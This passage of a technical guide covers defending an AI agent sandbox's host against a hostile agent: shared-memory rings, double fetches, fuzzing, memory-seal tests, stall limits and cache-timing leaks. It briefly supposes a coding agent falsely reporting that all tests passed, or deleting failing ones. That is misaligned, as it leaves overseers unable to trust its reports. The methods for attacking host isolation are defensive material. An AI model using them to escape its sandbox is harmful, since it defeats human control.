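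The proposal contradicts itself on who should supply the buffers for calls from the host to the guest. In one place the guest always supplies them, and in another the host does. The choice affects security because a host that writes into buffers chosen by the guest must check every address before writing. If the host chose the buffers, it could keep their addresses in private memory.

The proposal also allows the host and guest to run at the same time on separate threads. The guest might then still be running while the host reads a message, so the host would depend much more on its copying code.

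### Ringmaster's defenses against a hostile operating system

The host needs protection from endless waiting as well as from false data. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) addresses both problems for small protected programs on Arm processors, such as one that plans a drone's path. These programs run outside Linux but use its files and networks through *io_uring*, a Linux interface with one ring for requests and another for results. The protected program must treat Linux as untrusted, just as the host must treat the agent.

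Ringmaster's library has each ring's size in advance and reads the size in shared memory only to confirm it. It limits the counters it reads to the valid range and copies each result into private memory. The functions that access the rings contain no locks or unbounded loops. If the request ring is full, the program gets an error and can do something else.

Each request also carries a number that comes back with its result, so the program can match the two. Linux could change this number, so Ringmaster puts its own increasing number in shared memory and keeps the program's original in a private table. Ringmaster ignores any result that doesn't match an open request. An agent's host can use the same method when it sends requests to the agent. If requests 41, 42 and 43 are open and the agent answers 42 twice, the host accepts the first answer, closes the request and ignores the second answer.

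Habeeb and Chen tested Ringmaster on a drone by killing the Linux process it relied on, using up the system's resources, and crashing Linux entirely. The path planner still steered the drone around an obstacle. Without Ringmaster, killing the path planner made the drone fail the test. These attacks mainly tested whether the program kept running, and were a weaker test of how well the library handles carefully falsified ring contents.

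The protection slowed large transfers only slightly. In tests with many operations at once, reading files was about 1% slower than with ordinary io_uring, writing was about 3% slower, and network speed was the same. A test that passed data through a pipe took 2.8 times as long, because each write had to finish before the next read. An agent that waits for each answer uses the queue in much the same way.

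### Stalls, floods and early reuse

An agent can keep a host busy or waiting without ever writing an invalid value. The host needs its own limits:

| What the agent does | Possible effect on the host | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| never sends a result | waits forever | a deadline for the whole run |
| signals repeatedly without sending a message | wakes up for nothing | a maximum number of checks per second |
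| refills each slot as soon as it is free | never gets to other agents | at most eight messages per turn |
| sends invalid messages repeatedly | fills its log | a maximum number of log entries per minute |
| never reads its answers | runs out of space for new ones | an error when the space is full |

The deadline should not restart when a message arrives, or the agent could extend it forever by sending occasional messages. The order-total task took 13.23 seconds, so a 60-second deadline would leave a comfortable margin. Tools that run for the agent need their own deadlines.

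A signal should do no more than prompt the host to check the counter. If each check takes 5 microseconds and the agent signals 100,000 times per second, a host that responds to every signal uses half a processor core. Checking at most 1,000 times per second reduces this to 0.5% of a core and delays a message by at most a millisecond.

Signals can also arrive too early. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi point out that Linux normally enables a device's interrupt as soon as the driver registers for it, so a malicious device can trigger the driver's code before the driver's data is ready. Earlier patches for this problem didn't work with every kind of interrupt. An agent's host should connect the signal last, after setting up its private counters, and disconnect it before freeing anything.

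A program can stall just by reading shared memory that the other side supplied, because the other side may have moved that memory out of RAM. Obenour (2025), in *hardware domain and control domain separation*, describes this problem for some virtio graphics and file-sharing devices. The host can avoid it by supplying the region itself and locking it in RAM.

Reusing a buffer too early is mostly a danger when the host cancels a operation. Suppose a tool call misses its deadline, and the host gives the call's answer buffer to a second agent while a worker thread is still writing the first agent's answer. The second agent could then read the first agent's data. The host should reuse the buffer only after the worker has stopped. The host can rely on an agent's own report that it has finished reading an answer, because a false report can corrupt only that agent's data.

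### A warning about a value the other side can change

In May 2026, Linux developers disagreed about how a driver should react to an impossible value in a ring. Sungho Bae had proposed a function that resets a virtio queue when a computer wakes from sleep. For a split queue, the function compares the driver's private copy of the available ring's counter with the one in shared memory. If they differ, it prints a warning and returns an error. An earlier version printed the warning but reset the queue anyway.

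The patch-review service Sashiko reported that a malicious host can trigger the warning by changing the shared counter. On many systems a warning only adds lines to the log, but administrators can configure Linux to halt when one occurs.

Bae (2026), in *virtio_ring*, called this a good point but argued that the warning was never meant to validate hostile input. The device should have stopped before the function runs, so a difference would indicate a bug in the guest's own code. A host that could still change the ring then could also corrupt almost any other part of the queue, so returning the error without the warning would hardly make the guest safer.

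Bae's argument is reasonable for a guest that can't prevent its host from stopping it. Slides from KVM Forum, a conference for virtualization developers, list denial of service as a threat that confidential virtual machines do not address. For the same reason, Kleen accepted that a malicious host could flood the guest's log.

The host has to keep running whatever the agent does. If it reads a write counter of 109, it should end that agent's run through its normal error handling and add one entry to a size-limited log. Assertions that stop the program are useful for checking the host's private counters, which the agent can't change.

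## Testing that the isolation holds

A single forgotten memory mapping can break the isolation in an otherwise careful design, so a reviewer deciding whether to accept the finished system should attack it, first by running hostile code inside the sandbox with the highest privileges an agent could gain there, then by sending hostile data to the host's reading code.

### Writing to the host's pages from inside the sandbox

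If the host and agent are two Linux processes, a test program takes the agent's place, with the same user ID, system-call filter and file descriptors. For the 14-page layout, the test goes like this:

1. The host fills pages 0 to 4 with known data and keeps a private copy.
2. For each of these pages, the test program starts one child process that inverts the first byte and another that inverts the last. All ten children must die from a memory fault.
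3. The program calls `mprotect` to add write permission to its existing mapping. The call must fail.
4. It requests a new writable mapping, using the file descriptor it received and then one it has reopened through `/proc/self/fd`. Reopening the file may succeed, but both mappings must fail.
5. On the reopened descriptor, it calls `write`, `ftruncate` and `fallocate`, which can replace a page's contents with zeros. All three calls must fail.
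6. The host compares all 20,480 bytes with its private copy.

The children invert the bytes because storing a value that was already there would leave the page unchanged even if the write succeeded. Step 5 needs the reopened descriptor because `ftruncate` always fails on a read-only one, which would hide a missing seal.

The program should also write to page 5, and this write must succeed. Otherwise the faults in step 2 may only mean that the program used the wrong address. The reviewer should then repeat the test on a build that omits the future-write seal and sends the agent a read-write descriptor. If the test still passes on this build, it can't detect missing write protection.

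In a virtual machine, the test code has to run in the guest's kernel, where it can set the write bit in the guest's own page table. KVM doesn't notify the guest of a forbidden write, so the reviewer has to look for it on the host. The ten writes should cause ten exits, at addresses from 0x100000000 to 0x100004FFF, and leave the data unchanged. The code should also send the virtual disk a request to read a block into page 0, and the host's device code has to refuse it.

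### Inspecting mappings, file descriptors, seals and slots

These attacks cover only the routes that the reviewer thought of. Inspection can reveal others. On Linux, the file `/proc/PID/maps` lists a process's mappings, where PID is the process's number. A correct entry for the task pages looks like this:

```
00040000-00045000 r--s 00000000 00:01 4711 /memfd:task (deleted)
```

The range covers 0x5000 (20,480) bytes. The letters `r--s` mean that the process can read the pages, can't write or execute them, and shares them. The numbers `00:01` and `4711` identify the memory file. The reviewer should search for this pair in every process in the sandbox, and no matching entry may have a `w` in its permissions. The related file `smaps` lists more flags for each mapping. The flag `mw` must also be absent, because it means that `mprotect` could still add write permission.

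The directory `/proc/PID/fdinfo` shows the access mode of each open file. The number after `flags:` ends in 0 for a read-only descriptor and in 2 for a read-write one. A read-write descriptor for the task file is harmless as long as the future-write seal is in place, but it usually means the host sent the wrong descriptor.

The host checks the seals by calling `fcntl` with `F_GET_SEALS`, which returns the sum of the values for the seals that are set: 1 for the seal against further seals, 2 for shrink, 4 for grow, 8 for write and 16 for future write. The call should return 23 (1 + 2 + 4 + 16) for the task file and 7 (1 + 2 + 4) for the agent's file. Recent kernels may add 32 for a seal on the file's execute permission.

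KVM has no call that lists a virtual machine's memory slots, but the reviewer can trace the host process from its start and record every slot it creates or deletes. No writable slot may use the same host memory as pages 0 to 4. The reviewer can check this by comparing host address ranges, which overlap if each starts before the other ends. If the host has mapped one memory file at two addresses, the reviewer also has to compare positions in the file.

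### Repeating the tests after a restore or a remapping

A passing test shows only that the isolation held when the test ran. Hyperlight lets operators reuse a sandbox by saving a snapshot and restoring it later, and other sandboxes have similar features. If restoring creates a new memory file, the new file has none of the old one's seals. If the host deletes and recreates a KVM slot, for example to freeze a result, one missing flag makes the new slot writable. The reviewer should therefore run the permission tests before the first snapshot, after a restore, and after every operation that remaps the region.

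Restoring a snapshot can also make the two sides' counters inconsistent. Suppose the host saves a snapshot after 100 messages, continues to 140 and then restores it. The agent's write counter goes back to 100, but the host's read counter stays at 140. 100 − 140 wraps to a huge number, so the host ends the run even though the agent did nothing wrong. The host needs to restore its private read counter at the same time, from a record the agent can't write.

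An attacker can also use a saved snapshot to get in. QEMU treats saved device state as untrusted, even though it normally wrote that state itself, because users can share the files that contain it. Tests of the restore code should include snapshots with false lengths and counters.

### Fuzzing the host's reading code

The permission tests don't cover the agent's own nine pages, where any write is allowed. The reviewer should test those pages by fuzzing the function that copies and checks messages.

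Hyperlight's continuous-fuzzing rule also covers host functions that use guest data only indirectly. For Rust code, Hyperlight recommends cargo-fuzz. Reaching the target of 500 million inputs without a crash takes about 14 hours at an assumed 10,000 inputs per second. If the host also calls functions in the guest, developers have to simulate the guest's side, and Hyperlight warns that the simulation may behave differently from the real guest and have different bugs. Hyperlight also requires a security audit of any host process that handles files, networks, encryption keys or other sensitive resources for guests.

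Half a billion random inputs would cover only about one in 37 billion of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of a single 8-byte offset, so the fuzzer should start from values near the limits. For the 14-page layout, these include message lengths of 0, 4,088, 4,089 and 2⁶⁴ − 1, and write counters one below the host's read counter and nine above it.

Tests should also vary the order of messages. QEMU warns developers that a guest may start an operation before the device is ready, or send new requests while an earlier one is unfinished. A fuzzer for an agent's host should answer requests twice, answer canceled requests, and send a final result before the first tool call.

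Memory errors are easier to detect in a build with AddressSanitizer, a compiler feature that stops a program when it accesses memory outside a valid object. Without it, a read a few bytes past a buffer often has no visible effect. The reviewer should also fuzz the release build, because AddressSanitizer's checks can change the timing and the compiled code.

Developers of virtual machines already fuzz shared queues in this way. In Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, the host's drivers read data from a possibly malicious guest through ring buffers that both sides map. Microsoft's *Fuzzing para-virtualized devices in Hyper-V* (2019) calls these drivers prime candidates for fuzzing. In Android's protected virtual machines, the guest has to withstand a malicious host instead. The virtio code in U-Boot, a program that starts operating systems, had no protection against such a host, according to slides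 for KVM Forum's *Virtio fuzzing* (2022). In *fuzz*, Scull (2022) added a fuzzer that changes the ring from the device's side. It found unchecked values that could make U-Boot's driver follow wild pointers.

### Changing memory during a read

An ordinary fuzzer doesn't change a message after preparing it, so it can't find a double fetch. One remedy is to add a second thread that keeps changing the slot while the host reads it. The thread should switch the length between 64, which the host accepts, and 60,000, which overflows the host's buffer, because two random values would usually both fail the length check.

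If a vulnerable read has a chance *p* of failing on each attempt, *n* independent attempts miss the bug with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance of missing the bug after 300,000 attempts is about 5%. At half a microsecond per read, those attempts take 0.15 seconds. An hour allows 7.2 billion attempts, which leaves the same 5% chance of missing a bug that appears about once in 2.4 billion reads. But two threads can settle into a fixed timing that always misses the moment when the read is vulnerable, so the second thread should vary its delays.

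Timing matters less if the fuzzer controls what each read returns. Elena (2023), a developer on a project to harden Linux guests for Intel's confidential virtual machines, described two methods for virtio in a mailing-list message. One injects fuzzed values into the functions that drivers use to read data from the host, and the other changes the shared pages directly. An agent's host can use the first method if all its reads of shared memory go through one function. In a test build, that function returns 64 the first time the host reads the length and 60,000 the second time, so a double fetch in the source code fails the test on every run. Reads that the compiler adds bypass the function, so the reviewer still needs to run the second thread and inspect the compiled code.

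Some double fetches never crash the host. If the host approves `read_orders` and then runs `delete_orders`, AddressSanitizer reports nothing. The test build should record each value when the host checks it and again when the host uses it, and stop if they differ.

### Checking queue code with loom

Queue code can also fail when neither side is malicious, for example if the consumer sees the new counter before it sees the message. Such a bug may appear only on certain processors, in which case repeating the test on other machines won't reveal it.

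Loom, a testing tool for concurrent Rust code, runs a small test many times, systematically trying different orders of operations that the C11 memory model allows rather than leaving the order to chance. In a test of the eight-slot ring, one thread would write a message and raise the write counter, while another would wait for the counter to rise and then read the message. If the developer has left out the acquire load or the release store, Loom can find an order in which the reader gets old data. It can also save the failing order to a file so that the developer can replay it.

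The models have to be small because the number of possible interleavings grows quickly with the number of steps and threads. Two threads with 5 steps each can interleave in 252 ways, two threads with 10 steps each in 184,756, and three threads with 5 steps each in 756,756. Loom skips orders that have the same effect and limits the number of threads. Developers can also limit how often one thread may interrupt another. According to Loom's documentation, a limit of two or three interruptions is enough to catch most bugs.

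According to its README, Loom doesn't explore some orders that C11 permits, so even a small model can pass with a bug remaining. It also treats the strictest memory ordering as a weaker one, which causes false alarms. Loom tracks only its own replacement types, whereas a real shared region consists of plain bytes. andreiltd's proposed queue code for Hyperlight therefore uses Loom's atomic types in place of the shared fields during tests, and runs the tests automatically when developers propose changes.

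Loom also doesn't generate hostile values, so the developer has to write a producer that sets its counter to 109 when the host has read 100 messages, and check that the host rejects that value.

### What researchers found at other interfaces

Many interfaces began as calls between parts of one program that trusted each other. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu et al., 2022) tests what happens when developers put an isolation boundary between those parts. Its tool, ConfFuzz, intercepts calls between two components of a running program and treats one as hostile. It alters arguments, return values and shared data, and uses AddressSanitizer to detect crashes in the other component. It then looks for the smallest set of changes that still causes each crash.

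They applied ConfFuzz to 25 applications and 36 interfaces, in 39 combinations. It produced 15,371 crashes, which they reduced to 629 distinct bugs:

| Direction of the attack | Example | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated component attacks the program that uses it | an image library in a sandbox | 379 |
| Rest of the program attacks a protected component | a library that holds encryption keys | 250 |

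The first row corresponds to an agent attacking its host. More than three-quarters of the combinations had at least one bug that let the attacker write to the victim's memory.

These are potential vulnerabilities in software whose developers never intended the interface as a security boundary, so a host designed for hostile agents should have fewer. But ConfFuzz reached only 4% of the functions in one interface and didn't look for double fetches or data leaks.

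The number of functions in an interface had almost no correlation with the number of bugs. The complexity of the data mattered more. A module for the Apache web server receives a request structure with more than 75 fields, most of them pointers. Isolating a Markdown module at that interface gave 5.5 times as many bugs as isolating the Markdown library inside it, though the module's interface has only one function. Three combinations had no bugs, and in the cases that Lefeuvre and colleagues examined, the trusted program only sent data. Pages 0 to 4 of the 14-page layout work the same way.

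About 42% of the crashes needed more than one altered value. Often one of these was a false error code that led the program into error-handling code with a second bug. In a third of the cases where the isolated component was hostile, it could crash more than one other component because the program had passed on bad data without checking it. The fuzzer should therefore run the host's real tool code and error handlers as well as the message parser.

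ConfFuzz also found a decade-old bug in Nginx, a web server in which a privileged master process supervises workers. When a worker crashes, the master releases any locks the worker held in shared memory. A hostile worker could falsify a lock and then deliberately crash, making the master follow a false pointer. This did limited damage because the master would overwrite only bytes that matched the worker's process number. A host can avoid such bugs by keeping locks out of the shared region. The reviewer should also test the host's cleanup code by killing the agent at different points during a message.

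Huang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 20 systems that isolate device drivers from an operating system's kernel. Almost all of them stop a driver from changing the kernel's memory directly, but few check the data that the two exchange. Huang and colleagues sort the remaining flaws into three classes, each with an equivalent in an agent's host:

| Class | What a hostile driver can do | What a hostile agent can do |
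|---|---|---|
| Shared data | falsify a pointer, length or type, or read fields it doesn't need | falsify a message, or read old data on a task page |
| Concurrency | change data after a check, or corrupt a shared lock | change a slot during a read |
| Control transfer | call permitted functions in a harmful order, or never release a lock | answer twice, or never finish |

The study then traced data from 11 Linux drivers to risky operations in the kernel. Manual review left 274 paths that could affect the kernel's memory safety and 558 that could change a decision in its code. Only five locks were open to corruption. The summary's average of 33 flaws per driver must leave out some of the detailed results, since one network driver alone had 1,234 unverified cases of false error codes.

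Researchers wrote attack programs for up to ten examples of each type of flaw to find out how many of these flaws an attacker could use. Between 60% and 100% of the attacks worked, depending on the type. Most failures occurred because the kernel checked the data later. The attacks ran against extracted pieces of kernel code, not a complete system, so the success rates may be lower in practice.

The clearest lesson for designers is to share less. If the kernel had copied everything the network driver could reach through pointers, it would have shared about 999,000 fields, but only 1,983 needed to pass between the kernel and the driver.

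### An acceptance table

A reviewer can reject a design if any of these tests fails:

| Property | Test | Sign of failure | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change the task | invert bytes on pages 0–4, from the guest's kernel if there is one | a byte differs from the host's private copy | a second writable mapping or slot |
| The agent can't gain write access | call `mprotect`, map the file again, reopen it | any writable mapping | file descriptor sent before the seal |
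| The region can't shrink | call `ftruncate` on both files | the size changes | missing shrink seal |
| The protection survives a restore | repeat the tests above | any different result | new file without seals, or slot without its flag |
| The host rejects malformed messages | fuzz with AddressSanitizer | a crash, hang or memory error | unchecked length inside a message |
| The host uses the value it checked | return a different value on each read, and change memory from a second thread | checked and used values differ | a second read of the slot |
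| The queue works in every order tested | model it in loom | a message read before it is complete | missing acquire or release |
| One agent can't stop the host | send floods, false counters or nothing at all | other agents miss their deadlines | no limit on time or messages |

The limits on size and time should be in the test plan before testing starts, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results.

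### What a pass does not show

Even a thorough test can miss bugs. Intel says its method for hardening Linux guests does not guarantee complete security. These tests also don't cover some problems.

Even when the isolation holds, an agent can send the host a false result in a well-formed message. A coding agent might report that all 214 of a project's tests passed when 9 failed, or it might have deleted the 9 failing tests. The host accepts the message because it has the right length and type. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* likewise doesn't count a wrongly computed value as a vulnerability if the error stays inside the sandbox. To check the agent's report, the host can run the tests itself in a new sandbox, with its own copy of the test files. If the host can't check a result independently, it can limit what the result triggers, for example by requiring a person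 to approve a payment.

Read-only pages can still leak information through timing. Suppose two agents have read-only mappings of the same physical table of tax rates, with each country's rate in its own 64-byte block. Processors cache memory in blocks of about this size, so the first agent can use the cache-timing method from the double-fetch attacks to detect that someone, probably the second agent, has just read France's block. The first agent can thus learn which country the second is probably working on without writing anything or reading the second agent's private memory.

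The host can prevent this by giving each agent its own physical copy and turning off any feature that merges identical pages. For the five host-written pages, that takes 20,480 bytes per agent. Copying a large base image for every sandbox takes more memory, so an operator might keep one copy per customer. Separate copies don't stop an agent from measuring how other programs displace its own data from the cache. Preventing that requires separate processor cores or a partitioned cache.

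All the permissions depend on software and hardware that may be faulty. According to an advisory from Hafnium, a hypervisor for Arm processors, memory accesses may still be unfinished after the processor has cleared the cached page-table entries that allowed them. If a host freezes a page by changing its permissions, a write that began earlier could then arrive after the host's check. A test that tries to write after the freeze would pass despite this bug. The host needs the hypervisor's fix. It can also avoid relying on the freeze for small messages by copying them before checking them.

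Other bugs bypass the shared region. QEMU's *[Security] lsi53c895a* describes a flaw in an emulated disk controller that let a guest read and write the host process's private memory. The attack failed on a patched build. Besides installing patches, an operator can remove devices that the agent doesn't need. Hyperlight's library gives its guests no devices and can limit the system calls available to host functions, so that a bug in one of those functions does less damage.

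Hypervisor developers can also fuzz the hypervisor itself. SYZOS, a tool described in slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, runs inside a guest and sends the hypervisor unusual commands, including ones that start and alter a second virtual machine inside that guest. Operators can at least rerun the acceptance tests after each update, since it may change how the kernel or hypervisor handles a mapping.
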